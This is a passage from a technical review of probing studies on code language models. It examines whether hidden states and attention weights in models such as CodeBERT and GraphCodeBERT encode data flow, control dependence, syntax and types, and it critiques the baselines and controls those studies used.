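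The leftover table also lists errors of 0.046 for CodeT5's encoder and 0.080 for PLBART's on "is variable misused". In the usual form of this test, a researcher replaces one occurrence of a variable with another variable from the same function and asks whether the occurrence is wrong. This test comes closer to data dependence because the swap changes the def-use edges. For example, if line 6 returned n instead of s, nothing would read the values assigned to s.

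Still, a model can detect many swaps without tracing data flow. Returning t, for example, would produce a string where the function should return an integer, so types alone can reveal the mistake. The error rates are also hard to judge without knowing what share of the variables were wrong. If 30% were, which is the share of brackets that Troshin and Chirkova corrupt in a similar task, always answering "correct" would have an error rate of 0.30, and both models would do far better than that. If only 5% were, CodeT5 would barely beat the constant answer.

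### Hiding punctuation, keywords and names

To find out which parts of the source text matter, Troshin and Chirkova changed the input to PLBART and BERT in three ways. They replaced all punctuation with a mask token, did the same with keywords such as `for` and `if`, or renamed the variables to `var1`, `var2` and so on.

Masking punctuation lowered performance the most on every task except predicting a variable's name. It brought PLBART down to about BERT's level or below. Masking keywords made little difference. Renaming lowered performance the most on the name-prediction task, and Troshin and Chirkova conclude that the models also rely on names in variable-related tasks.

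For data flow, this pattern fits a probe that relies on surface cues. Equals signs and semicolons show where assignments begin and end, and braces mark scope. But masking punctuation also makes the input very unlike the code PLBART was trained on, which could degrade the model's hidden states in general. Renaming leaves the same-name shortcut intact.

### Dependences between tool calls

Some edge probes from 2026 use much larger models but look for dependences outside source code. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling external functions, or tools. One call might return a customer's ID, which a later call uses to fetch an order. This dependence resembles a def-use edge between two statements. Sun and Kazakov still cite Troshin and Chirkova's study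 and GraphCodeBERT as their precedents for data flow in code.

They ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop and recorded 105 runs with at least two tool calls. An edge joins two calls if at least four consecutive characters from the earlier call's output reappear in the later call's arguments. Of the 1,129 pairs of calls, 286 had an edge, and unlike Troshin and Chirkova, they kept all the non-edges. For each call, they took the hidden state just after it ended and averaged it over seven layers. They then trained a linear probe on each pair's concatenated vectors and always tested it on a run it had not seen in training.

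| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, linear probe | 0.869 |
| Hidden states, MLP | 0.866 |
| Positions of the calls, tool names and text overlap | 0.830 |
| Positions and tool names | 0.823 |
| Positions only | 0.792 |
| Positions and hidden states of an untrained copy of the model | 0.738 |
| Hidden states, shuffled labels (average of 500 runs) | 0.491 |

The hidden states clearly carry information about the edges, but a classifier can get most of the score without them. A classifier given only the positions of the two calls in the sequence reaches an AUC of 0.792, because the agent tends to find the user, then get the order, then change or cancel it. The probe beats the text-overlap baseline by 0.039 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.063). That baseline could be stronger, because the labels themselves come from text overlap and a classifier that applied the labelling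 rule exactly should score close to 1.

The probe also has the same limitation as Troshin and Chirkova's. It can learn that customer lookups tend to supply values and that order changes tend to use them, but not which lookup goes with which change when a run contains several. The MLP could in principle learn these pairings, but it has more than ten million weights and only 1,129 training pairs, so its failure to improve on the linear probe is only weak evidence that comparing the two vectors wouldn't help. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026), which probes for the graph of dependences between statements in a reasoning problem, avoids this limitation by predicting graph distance from the absolute difference between two vectors.

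Some evidence suggests that the probe picks up more than the shop's routine. Among pairs of calls with the same two tools, it still separated edges from non-edges with an AUC of 0.774, though the AUC for individual tool pairs ranged from 0.639 to 1.000. Sun and Kazakov also changed the output of one call in each run and let the agent continue. Swapping one ID for another barely changed the edges that the probe predicted (a standardised effect of 0.06), while replacing the whole output with an empty result changed them considerably (0.87). They take this as a sign that the probe tracks the structure of the dependences rather than particular values. However, only 32 of the 120 swaps changed an ID that a later call was supposed to use, and an empty result is a much bigger disturbance than a changed ID.

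The probe's AUC rose to 0.947 when Sun and Kazakov used a stricter labelling rule, which drew an edge only when a later call reused a complete ID in a field meant for IDs. The score from positions alone fell to 0.658. The original labels may have lowered the probe's AUC by including accidental text matches. However, the paper reports 286 edges under the original labels in one place and 414 in another, for the same 1,129 pairs.

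The result also held for Llama-3.3-70B on the shop task, with an AUC of 0.912, and for direct edges on four other benchmarks, with AUCs between 0.849 and 0.960. Indirect dependences, where one call feeds another through intermediate calls, were easier to predict, partly because the non-edges in that comparison were easier to classify. The probe's AUC for them was 0.986, against 0.823 for positions alone. On a benchmark where the model plans all its calls at once, positions alone predicted indirect dependences as well as the probe did (AUC 0.891 against 0.888).

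Sun and Kazakov then tested whether these hidden states affect what the agent does. They found 80 pairs of runs that used the same tools up to some point but differed in one edge, and copied the hidden state of the earlier call from one run into the other. At layer 57 of 64, this moved the probe's predictions at a later, unaltered position slightly towards the run that supplied the state. At layer 41, it moved them away from that run. Copying the state never changed the agent's next tool call in either Qwen or Llama.

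All of these labels cover only reused values. If a call returns a list and the agent passes its length to the next call, there is no edge, although this would be an ordinary data dependence in a program. There is also no edge if the agent makes a call only because an earlier one succeeded, which would be a control dependence in a program.

### Data flow through a model call

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead studies data flow through calls to a language model. Many programs now insert values such as a user's question or a retrieved document into a prompt and use the model's answer. To follow data through such a program, an analyser has to determine which of those values influenced the answer. The edges run from parts of the prompt to the output, and people or other models have to judge whether each edge exists, because there is no source code between the two to analyse.

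Their method records the model's attention to each inserted value while the model produces its answer, and learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used the value. On 19,672 pairs of values and outputs from programs not seen in training, it reached an average F1 score of 81.1 to 86.7 (out of 100) across four open models. A probe on hidden states did significantly worse with the same labels, possibly because an attention weight already results from comparing two tokens. However, a model can attend to a value without using it, so attention alone is not enough. In one example, the model attends to a delimiter that has no influence on its answer.

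## Rebuilding control- and data-dependence graphs from hidden states

Troshin and Chirkova's edge task covers only data flow. In the main study that also probes for control dependence, Ma and colleagues tried to recover three graphs from hidden states. They tested one pair of statements at a time, using a probe that can compare two vectors. The probe found control dependences in CodeBERT more reliably than data dependences. However, it scored nearly as well on a copy of CodeBERT with random weights, so most of the score does not come from what CodeBERT learned.

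The study exists in three versions. The earliest tests only CodeBERT and reports a score for every layer. The next, *Are Code Pre-trained Models Powerful to Learn Code Syntax and Semantics?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2023), adds GraphCodeBERT and control-flow graphs. The 2024 journal version covers seven models: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder, CodeT5+, StarCoder and CodeLlama. The two later versions show dependence scores only as curves, so exact scores are available only for CodeBERT.

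### From programs to pairs of statements

The programs are solutions to programming exercises, 75,000 in Java (from Java250) and 52,000 in C and C++ (from POJ-104). After reformatting them, Ma and colleagues used Joern to analyse each function separately, so the graphs contain no dependences between functions. Each node holds a statement or a condition. If one node's code was part of its neighbour's code, they merged the two. For example, they would merge a node containing only `n` into a neighbouring node containing `s = n`.

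Attention pooling then turns each node's span into one vector, and an MLP takes the vectors for each pair of nodes as input. Ma and colleagues trained a new probe for each layer, repeated the training with several random seeds and averaged the results.

Solutions to the same exercise often resemble each other, sometimes down to the variable names. The study lists no separate test set for Java250. If Ma and colleagues split the collection at random, many test programs would closely resemble training programs, which would help a probe that memorises typical pairs of statements.

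### Predicting edges

In the task that Ma and colleagues call semantic relation prediction, the probe decides whether a graph has an edge between two nodes. Let s₀ be the span of node Nᵢ and s₁ the span of node Nⱼ. For a graph g, the label is

label(s₀, s₁) = 1 if g has an edge Nᵢ → Nⱼ, and 0 if it does not.

Here g is the control-dependence graph, the data-dependence graph or the control-flow graph. In the six-line function from the start, line 2 sets s to 0, line 3 tests whether n is larger than 10, line 4 sets s to n if it is, line 5 sets an unrelated string, and line 6 returns s. Its lines form 15 pairs. For each graph there is a simple rule that does well on them:

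| Graph | Edges | Simple rule | MCC of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control dependence | 3→4 | a condition and the line right after it | 1.00 |
| Data dependence | 1→3, 1→4, 2→6, 4→6 | the two lines share a variable | 0.74 |
| Control flow | 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 3→5, 4→5, 5→6 | the two lines are consecutive | 0.87 |

A probe that gave correct answers for the right reasons would need much more than these rules. For control dependence, it would need information that the condition determines whether line 4 runs but not whether line 5 runs, even though either line can run directly after the condition. For data dependence, it would need information that the 0 from line 2 can reach line 6 by a path that skips line 4. Control flow is simpler because the only complication is the jump from line 3 to line 5.

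The published formula doesn't make clear which pairs count as non-edges. It covers all three graphs at once, labelling a pair 1 if any graph has the edge and 0 if none does. Ma and colleagues report a separate score for each graph, so the 1 must refer to a single graph, but the 0 could still mean that the pair has no edge in any of the three. If so, the non-edges for control dependence in the six-line function would be (1, 5), (1, 6), (2, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). None of these pairs are adjacent lines, so a probe could pick out 3→4 merely because its lines are.

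### CodeBERT compared with random weights

In the journal version's curves, even CodeBERT has an MCC above 0.60 for both kinds of dependence. Scores are highest for control dependence, followed by data dependence and then control flow.

The earliest version has the exact figures for CodeBERT, without control flow. It also has a comparison that makes them much easier to judge, because Ma and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of CodeBERT with random weights. These are the MCC values for predicting edges:

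| Graph | Programs | Random weights, best layer | CodeBERT, layer 0 | CodeBERT, best layer | Gain over random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control dependence | Java250 | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.830 | 0.082 |
| Control dependence | POJ-104 | 0.720 | 0.722 | 0.798 | 0.078 |
| Data dependence | Java250 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.687 | 0.043 |
| Data dependence | POJ-104 | 0.588 | 0.592 | 0.628 | 0.039 |

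A network with random weights has learned nothing about code, but its hidden states still carry the identity and position of each token. Given these and many labelled examples, the probe reaches about 90% or more of the MCC it gets from CodeBERT's best layer, so it can learn much of the task itself. CodeBERT's layer 0 leads to the same conclusion. It consists of the input vectors, which don't yet combine information from different tokens, so the probe itself has to learn how two statements relate.

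On the C and C++ programs, training raises the best accuracy from 84.7% to 89.3% for control dependence and from 78.6% to 81.2% for data dependence. For control dependence, the gain of about 0.08 in MCC is a better guide to what CodeBERT has learned to represent than its total MCC of 0.83. Even that gain could come from CodeBERT's layers making simple cues easier for the probe to use.

The same tables also give accuracy and F1, which together with MCC are consistent with a test set in which half the pairs are edges. Assuming that split, the scores imply that the probe on random weights finds about 73% of the data dependences in the Java programs and wrongly reports one for about 10% of the other pairs. With CodeBERT's layer 6, it finds about 81% and wrongly reports one for about 12% of the other pairs. Part of the effect of pretraining on data dependence is therefore that the probe predicts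 edges more often.

### Belonging to the same graph

A program can set a variable in its first line and read it hundreds of lines later. To test whether hidden states reflect such long-range connections, Ma and colleagues devised a task called semantic propagation prediction, or inGraph. It asks whether two spans belong to the same dependence graph, however far apart they are:

label(s₀, s₁) = 1 if Nᵢ and Nⱼ are both in g, and 0 if Nᵢ is in g but Nⱼ is not.

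Here g is either the control-dependence or the data-dependence graph. In the paper's example, a C function prints a fixed message, then returns a + b if a is larger than 10 and b otherwise. The print statement is outside the control-dependence graph, so the graph must leave out the extra ENTRY node of Ferrante and colleagues, since every statement that always runs depends on ENTRY.

In the six-line function, every line except line 5 is in the data-dependence graph. The ten pairs among those five lines get the label 1, and the five pairs that include line 5 get the label 0. Only half of the ten positive pairs have a chain of def-use edges leading from one line to the other. Lines 1 and 2 are both in the graph, but neither the value of n nor the 0 that line 2 assigns affects the other. A stricter task would require a def-use chain between the two lines, as program slicing does when it collects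 the statements that can affect a given one. Slicing is one of the main uses of dependence graphs described in Horwitz and Reps's *The Use of Program Dependence Graphs in Software Engineering*.

The formula also makes the task easier than it looks. One span is always in the graph, so with a single graph per function the label depends only on the other span. The probe only has to recognise whether that span's statement has any dependence, without relating the two spans. For data dependence, this is often visible in the statement itself. A statement that prints a fixed message mentions no variable, so it has no data dependence through one. A statement that mentions a variable usually has some dependence, because people rarely write a variable into a working program without using it. Line 5 of the six-line function is an exception, since nothing reads t.

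The scores fit this explanation. For the data-dependence graph, CodeBERT's best layer reaches an MCC of 0.952 on Java250 and 0.953 on POJ-104, but random weights already give 0.911 and 0.933. These scores are far higher than those for single data-dependence edges, even though the task was meant to capture longer-range relations.

In the journal version, the order reverses on inGraph, and data dependence scores higher than control dependence. This is probably due more to the difference between the tasks than to any difference in what the models represent. A statement such as `s = n;` looks the same inside an `if` as outside it, so its own tokens don't show whether it is in the control-dependence graph, but they do show that it is very likely to be in the data-dependence graph. Control dependence scores higher when the probe has to find individual edges, because every control dependence starts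 at a condition and conditions are easy to recognise.

### How much nesting gives away

In a made-up function with 20 nodes, four are conditions, and each condition controls three ordinary statements. Of the 190 pairs of nodes, 12 are control dependences, each between a condition and an ordinary statement. Only 52 of the other 178 pairs, or 29%, have that form. On a test set with equal numbers of edges and randomly drawn non-edges, a rule that predicts a dependence whenever exactly one of the two nodes is a condition would have an expected accuracy of 85% and an MCC of about 0.74. This MCC is close to the 0.748 for random weights only by coincidence, but the example shows that a score of this size doesn't require any information about which condition controls which statement.

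Distance would improve the rule further, because a condition usually comes shortly before the statements it controls. The hidden states of a network with random weights include position, so a probe can use it. Layout may also help, because the reformatting makes indentation follow nesting exactly, but a probe can use indentation only if the spaces and line breaks are still in the text when the model processes it. Braces, where the programmer has used them, mark the nesting even without indentation, but they are outside the spans of the individual statements and can affect those spans' vectors only through the model's attention.

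Nesting is a good guide to control dependence in most code. In *Applications of High Level Control Flow*, Rosen represents a program's control flow as the nesting of its statements plus the disturbances caused by jumps such as goto. In today's Java and C, the common jumps are `break`, `continue` and an early `return`.

Such jumps make it possible to test for control dependence separately from nesting. In the earlier variant of the six-line function, with `return n;` on line 4, a rule based on nesting would find only one of the three control dependences, and its MCC on the 15 pairs would fall from 1.00 to 0.53. The paper's C example has the same structure. The final `return b;` is outside the `if`, but it is control dependent on the condition by the definition of Ferrante and colleagues, because it runs only if the first return does not. A probe tested only on dependences of this kind could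 not succeed by recognising nesting. The scores from Ma and colleagues combine these cases with ordinary nested ones, which are likely to be far more common.

Attention weights give another reason for doubt. Ma and colleagues found that attention in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT follows control dependence less well than data dependence or control flow, even though control dependence scored highest in edge prediction. This would be expected if much of the probe's control-dependence score came from recognising conditions, though attention weights are an imperfect guide to what hidden states contain.

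### Shared variable names

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a shared variable is the obvious cue for data dependence. In their example, the dependence between `a = b*2` and `c = a+10` is apparent from the text because both statements contain `a`. At layer 0, the two occurrences of `a` have the same token vector and differ only in position.

Their results make it possible to work out how good the shared-variable rule would have to be to match CodeBERT. Joern labels each data dependence with the variable it concerns, so nearly all edges should join statements that share a variable, and the rule would find nearly all of them. Its mistakes would be the non-edges that also share a variable. If f is the share of such pairs among the non-edges, and half of all test pairs are edges, then

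MCC of the rule = √((1 − f) / (1 + f)).

In the six-line function, 2 of the 11 non-edges share a variable, so f is 0.18 and the rule would have an MCC of about 0.83 on a balanced test set. The probe on CodeBERT's best layer has an MCC of 0.687 on Java250, which is worse than comparing names unless f is at least 0.36. Short solutions to exercises often have only a few variables, so f could be that high, and CodeBERT's score would then be more impressive than it looks. Counting the non-edges in the test set that share a variable would show whether it is.

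A probe can do worse than such a simple rule because, although an MLP can compare two vectors, it has to learn the comparison from examples, and pooling has already blended each statement's tokens into one vector. A statement such as `s = n;` mentions two variables, and the probe has to detect whether either also appears in the other statement. For control dependence, by contrast, it can do fairly well by examining each span separately.

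The low score for control flow may have a similar cause. Most control-flow edges join consecutive statements, which is easy to see in the source. A probe has to infer that two statements are consecutive from token positions in two pooled vectors, without information about statement length, and statements two lines apart look almost the same as neighbours in these vectors. The ranking of the three graphs may therefore depend more on how much comparison each relation requires of the probe than on how well the models represent it. Ma and colleagues interpret their probes as measuring how easy a property is to observe, and they say that poor performance does not mean the information is missing.

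GraphCodeBERT was trained partly to predict data-flow edges, so it should be clearly ahead of CodeBERT if the edge task measures data flow well. In the detailed results of Ma and colleagues, the two models did equally well on all three graphs. Their abstract calls GraphCodeBERT superior on control flow and data dependence, but the edge-prediction curves don't support this. GraphCodeBERT did better on inGraph, but that task is a weaker test of data flow. Troshin and Chirkova, whose labels were the same kind of edge GraphCodeBERT was trained on, did find it ahead.

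### Random labels and the other models

None of the three versions trains a probe on random labels, the control that Hewitt and Liang proposed to measure how much a probe can memorise. Memorisation is a concern here because thousands of solutions contain a loop with the condition `i < n` and the step `i++`, so a probe could learn that this pair has a data dependence even if the hidden states don't encode it.

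For CodeBERT, the comparison with random weights answers much of this concern. The probe can also memorise frequent statements from random vectors, so the random-weight scores of 0.748 and 0.644 on Java250 already include whatever memorising achieves with those vectors. The gain from training might arise because CodeBERT's vectors make common statements easier to recognise, or because they reflect the dependences themselves. A random-label control on both networks would help to tell these explanations apart.

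The journal version has neither control, so readers can't tell how much of its scores for CodeT5, UniXcoder, CodeT5+, StarCoder and CodeLlama comes from the models' training and how much the probe could achieve on models with random weights. The larger models also have longer vectors (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, against 768 in CodeBERT), which gives the probe more weights to train and may let it memorise more.

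Even a random-label control would not rule out a probe's reliance on surface cues. Sun and Kazakov's tool-call probe passed that control easily but was only modestly better than a classifier given just the positions of the calls. The equivalent baseline for control dependence would be a classifier that uses only nesting.

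## Clusters and attention weights instead of trained classifiers

Ma and colleagues' probes achieved most of their CodeBERT score even when the model's weights were random, so much of a probe's score can come from the trained classifier itself. Some researchers avoid training a classifier and instead examine how the vectors of token pairs cluster, or read the model's attention weights directly. Anand and colleagues did both and found signs of data flow that were sometimes clearer than the signs of syntax. They also claim that models store data flow non-linearly, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

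### How DirectProbe works

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, objected that a probe's score depends on the choice of classifier and even on its random starting point. On one English task, the accuracy of the same classifier varied by about 8 percentage points between training runs. Their method, DirectProbe, sorts labelled vectors into clusters instead:

1. Each training example starts as its own cluster.
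2. The algorithm picks the two closest clusters that have the same label, measuring the distance between their centres.
3. It merges them, unless the convex hull of the merged cluster (the smallest region without dents that contains all its points) would overlap a cluster with another label.
4. It repeats this with the next closest pair until no merge is possible.

Two convex hulls are separate exactly when a flat boundary fits between them. The algorithm therefore looks for a vector w and a number b such that w·x + b is at least 1 for every point x in one cluster and at most −1 for every point in the other.

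If three labels end up in three clusters, flat boundaries can separate the labels, and the encoding counts as linear. If there are more clusters than labels, at least one label is split into groups that the algorithm couldn't join. To measure the encoding's quality, DirectProbe assigns each held-out example to the nearest cluster and checks how often the labels match. On five English tasks, Zhou and Srikumar found that this accuracy closely followed that of the best classifier they could train.

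The number of clusters is a very strict test of linearity. In one of their tasks, which had 17 part-of-speech labels, four of the five models produced 17 clusters, and the fifth, RoBERTa-large, produced 1,487. Yet a linear classifier still fit 99.97% of the training examples from RoBERTa-large, so a few difficult examples can split almost perfectly separable classes into many clusters.

### Data flow and syntax in the clusters

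Anand and colleagues applied DirectProbe to 3,000 Python programs. For data flow, they labeled pairs of identifiers "comes from", "computed from" or "no edge". For syntax, they paired keywords with other tokens and used two sets of labels. One set was the number of steps between the tokens in the syntax tree (from 2 to 6), and the other was whether the tokens are siblings, meaning that they have the same parent.

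The table gives their results for each model's last layer. The two averages weight all labels equally. CodeRL is fine-tuned with feedback from test cases, CodeGen is a decoder, and CodeT5+ 220M-bi is a variant of CodeT5+ 220M.

| Model | Data-flow clusters | No edge | Comes from | Computed from | Data-flow average | Sibling average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 7 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
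| CodeT5 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| CodeT5+ 220M | 4 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| CodeT5+ 220M-bi | 3 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| CodeT5+ 770M | 4 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CodeRL | 6 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| CodeGen | 5 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| CodeT5+ 2B | 4 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

All the models do well on pairs with an edge and worse on pairs without one. Even GraphCodeBERT's clusters assign 29% of the "no edge" pairs to one of the edge labels. That would be a serious problem in a whole program, where most pairs have no edge. In the earlier example, a function with ten variables that each occur four times, 30 of the 780 pairs have an edge. If the "no edge" pairs in the test were typical, clusters as accurate as GraphCodeBERT's would find about 28 of those edges and wrongly report about 218 more.

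DirectProbe's results do not depend on training a classifier, but the same-name shortcut could still account for some of the accuracy on "comes from" edges.

GraphCodeBERT's accuracy on syntax-tree distance falls from 0.84 for tokens two steps apart to 0.57 for those six steps apart. When the second token is always an identifier, it falls from 0.79 to 0.49. Anand and colleagues conclude that the hidden states don't carry enough information to tell different syntactic structures apart. These scores are well below the 0.94 on "comes from" edges, but the gap may partly reflect the task design rather than syntax being harder to recover than data flow. The distance task has five labels instead of three, and confusing a distance of 5 with one of 6 counts as a complete error.

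The sibling task is a fairer comparison with the data-flow task because both test for a relation. GraphCodeBERT still does better on data flow, perhaps because it was trained on data-flow edges. Five of the other seven models do better on siblings, though CodeGen only barely. Small gaps between the averages mean little because the sibling task has only two labels and involves different kinds of token from the data-flow task.

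Results for tree distance are better under a more lenient measure. Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, trained a linear map so that distances between transformed vectors would match distances in the tree. On Python, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances was 0.85 at CodeBERT's layer 5, compared with 0.60 for its input vectors. A rank correlation can be high even if the predictions are often off by one step. The layer also matters, since layer 5 was the best of the 12 they tested, whereas Anand and colleagues' main results are for the last layer.

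### A copied row

The rows for CodeT5+ 770M and CodeT5+ 2B are identical in the data-flow columns, including the number of clusters. This is almost certainly a copying error. The two models differ on the syntax tasks, where the 2B model recognises 48% of non-siblings and the 770M model recognises 81%.

The error is more likely to be in the larger model's row. Anand and colleagues describe that model as poor at data flow, but its printed figures are among the better ones in the table. Until someone corrects the row, readers can't use the table to compare the two models on data flow, which weakens the paper's wider claim that larger models encode less about code.

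### Is the encoding non-linear?

Anand and colleagues report that all the models form significantly more clusters than there are labels, usually twice as many. They infer that hidden states encode syntax and data flow non-linearly and that simple probes are not enough to study them. If so, linear probes such as Troshin and Chirkova's would underestimate what the models encode.

Their own tables only partly support this. On data flow, GraphCodeBERT and CodeRL have at least twice as many clusters as labels, but four models have just one extra cluster (counting the doubtful row), and CodeT5+ 220M-bi has exactly three. There are also exceptions on syntax, where four of the eight models form exactly five clusters for keyword-identifier pairs with five distances.

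The extra clusters can also be tiny. An appendix lists the contents of the data-flow clusters for seven models, and for five of those models the fourth cluster contains only a single "no edge" pair. Zhou and Srikumar say clusters of one or two points can count as noise. Without that pair, each of the five models would have three clusters for three labels, which in DirectProbe is a sign of a linear encoding.

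Even when there are more clusters than labels, the cause might be how the researcher represents a pair. Zhou and Srikumar concatenated the two vectors in their experiments with pairs of English words. As in the earlier six-line Java function, no flat boundary between concatenated vectors can separate two edges from the two non-edges made by swapping ends between them. On those four pairs, DirectProbe would form at least three clusters for two labels, whatever vectors the model computed.

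Extra clusters show that a flat boundary can't completely separate the pairs, but the model may still store data flow in a simple form. A low cluster count also doesn't mean that the encoding is good. CodeT5+ 220M-bi has the only exact match on data flow, but its average accuracy is the lowest in the table.

### Turning attention weights into edges

An attention weight already relates two tokens, so a researcher doesn't have to combine the tokens' vectors. Anand and colleagues drew an edge between two tokens whenever the weight was above 0.05, then compared these edges with the relations in the program. They recovered about half of the data-flow relations and 30 to 40 percent of the syntactic ones.

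Names may again explain much of the advantage for data flow. The six-line function has five data-flow edges between variables, counting the step from n to s within line 4. A head that attended only to other occurrences of the same name would find four of them. A simple pattern could therefore recover half of the relations.

The missing syntactic relations are mostly between syntactic tokens and identifiers. In one example from Anand and colleagues, the keyword `if` attends to `is`, which belongs to the same condition, but not to the variable `ignore`. They found a similar split in the hidden states. When they projected the distances between vectors onto a plane, `def` was close to its brackets and colon, but identifiers were far from syntactic tokens, even from `=`. They argue that a model like this can't evaluate a condition and so can't work out which path a program will take. They suggest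 this could be a fundamental limitation of transformers, the type of network all these models use.

That conclusion goes well beyond the measurements. Information from `ignore` may reach `is` in one layer and `if` in the next, without any strong direct weight between `if` and `ignore`. A relation doesn't require proximity either, since GraphCodeBERT's clusters identify 93% of "computed from" edges even though `=` is far from the variables it connects. The study doesn't test control dependence directly, and the models it covers are too old and too small to establish a limit for all transformers.

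### How the threshold changed the conclusion

Two years earlier, Wan and colleagues had concluded that attention aligns strongly with syntax. They studied CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on 5,000 programs per analysis and counted two tokens as related if they had the same parent in the syntax tree. For each attention head, they calculated

p = related pairs with a weight above θ / all pairs with a weight above θ,

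with θ set to 0.3. The best head in CodeBERT reached 67.25%, and the best in GraphCodeBERT reached 59%.

This formula measures precision, the share of strong weights that join related tokens, but not recall, the share of related pairs that get a strong weight. A high threshold makes good recall difficult because a token's weights add up to one. At most three can exceed 0.3, whereas up to 19 can exceed 0.05. If a keyword has six related tokens, no head can connect it to all of them at the higher threshold.

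A made-up example shows how one head could support both conclusions. Suppose a program has 100 related pairs:

| Threshold | Pairs above it | Related pairs among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 70 | 35 | 50% | 35% |

A reader might conclude from the 0.3 row that the head follows syntax closely, but from the recall at 0.05 that it misses most of the syntax. Wan and colleagues also included any head with at least 100 strong weights over the whole sample, an average of only one strong weight per 50 programs. They took the value of 0.3 from earlier work and left its effect for later study.

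Anand and colleagues also raise the concern that a head may attend only to the next token, which often happens to be related. This concern applies less to Wan and colleagues, who state in a footnote that they don't count adjacent tokens as related. They also measured how much each head's attention varies between programs, to separate heads that respond to content from heads that respond only to position. The head with 67.25% was one that responds to content.

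With the lower threshold of 0.05, recall partly depends on program length. In a program of 15 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would give each token a weight of 0.067, so every pair would count as an edge and recall would be perfect. In programs of more than 20 tokens, an even spread falls below the threshold. Reporting precision and recall over a range of thresholds would avoid the need to justify a single value.

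Attention weights also leave out part of what a head does. A head's output for token i is the sum over all tokens j of

αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ),

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the vector that the head computes from token j. As Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out, a token with a large weight may contribute little if its f(xⱼ) is short.

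Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, applied this idea to CodeBERT by replacing the attention weight with the length of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). On Python, the best head's agreement with the syntax tree rose from 54.8% to 83.4% in layer 2 and from 38.8% to 76.7% in layer 4, though the plain weights did slightly better in a few layers. Part of the difference may come from the cutoff of 0.3. They kept it after rescaling the lengths to lie between 0 and 1, so it may select a different number of pairs. They tested only syntax, so the effect on data flow is unknown.

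### Counting heads for control dependence

Ma and colleagues counted the heads that give more attention to related tokens than to unrelated ones, so they did not have to choose a cutoff for each weight. For control dependence in Java, they found 65 to 77 such heads out of 144 in each of three small encoders, and none in the decoders.

The encoder counts, 45% to 53% of the heads, are close to what chance would produce if any difference counts, however small. A head with no real preference would then pass about half the time. With 144 independent heads of this kind, the expected count would be 72, with a standard deviation of 6, and all three results are within two standard deviations of 72. Control-dependent statements are also usually near their condition, so heads that attend more to nearby tokens should raise the count.

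Chance can't explain a count of zero among hundreds of heads. One possible cause is that a token in a decoder can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. A condition normally comes before the statements it controls, so a statement can attend to its condition but not the reverse.

The six-line function shows when this would matter. Treat each line as one token and suppose that a head spreads its attention evenly over every line it can see. Lines 3 and 4 are the only control-dependent pair, and the other 14 pairs are unrelated:

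| Weights compared | Decoder, related | Decoder, unrelated | Encoder, related | Encoder, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, both directions | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Average, related pair only from condition to statement | 0 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Total, both directions | 0.25 | 3.30 | 0.33 | 4.67 |

One-way attention alone doesn't explain the zero. It removes one direction from every pair, related or not, so comparing averages over both directions is still fair. Comparing totals would heavily favor the much larger set of unrelated pairs, but that would also be true in encoders, where about half of the heads passed.

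Position can introduce a subtler bias, because early tokens in a decoder have few others to attend to and so give each one a larger weight. If each line of a 20-line function attended evenly to itself and the lines before it, the average weight between two different lines would be 0.086, and a statement on line 12 or later would give its condition less than that. This could lower the count, but a head that strongly favours the preceding line would still pass the test for many control dependences.

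Only the second row of the table guarantees a zero. If the comparison uses attention from the condition to the statement, the related weight in a decoder is zero for every ordinary `if` or `while`, whatever the model has learned. Comparing each statement's attention to its own condition with its attention to other earlier conditions would remove this problem and much of the effect of set size.

The counts contain at least one error, since the table lists 977 heads for CodeLlama but the text gives a total of 960. The total is probably wrong, because the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads.

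## Reading variable and result types from hidden states

A type, unlike a data-flow edge, belongs to a single variable or expression, so a linear probe can in principle read it from one vector. Type probes score higher than most dependence probes, sometimes close to 100%. But they score highest where the source text shows the type, through a declaration or the form of a value such as `30328`. They do much worse where a model would have to infer the type from a function's code.

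Models make many type errors when they write code. Gorgone and Carcassi cite a 2025 finding by Mündler and colleagues that failed type checks account for nearly 94% of compilation errors in model-written TypeScript.

### Spotting misspelled types

In *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) included types in an early set of probing tasks for code. They took Java methods from projects that compile and, in half of the methods, swapped neighbouring letters in the names of primitive types (Java's built-in types, such as `int` and `boolean`), so `int s = 0;` might become `itn s = 0;`. They then trained a linear probe to detect whether a method contained a misspelled type.

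With 10,000 methods, the probe's accuracy was 97.20% on GraphCodeBERT, 93.85% on CodeBERT and 90.10% on CodeBERTa, a code model with only six layers. On the English model BERT, it was 86.85%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT's error rate was nearly five times GraphCodeBERT's, so training on code clearly helped. With only 100 examples, the probe on GraphCodeBERT did better than the probe on BERT with all 10,000. Still, Karmakar and Robbes were surprised by how close BERT came to the code models across their four tasks. BERT was again competitive on some tasks in a later suite of 15 tasks and eight code models.

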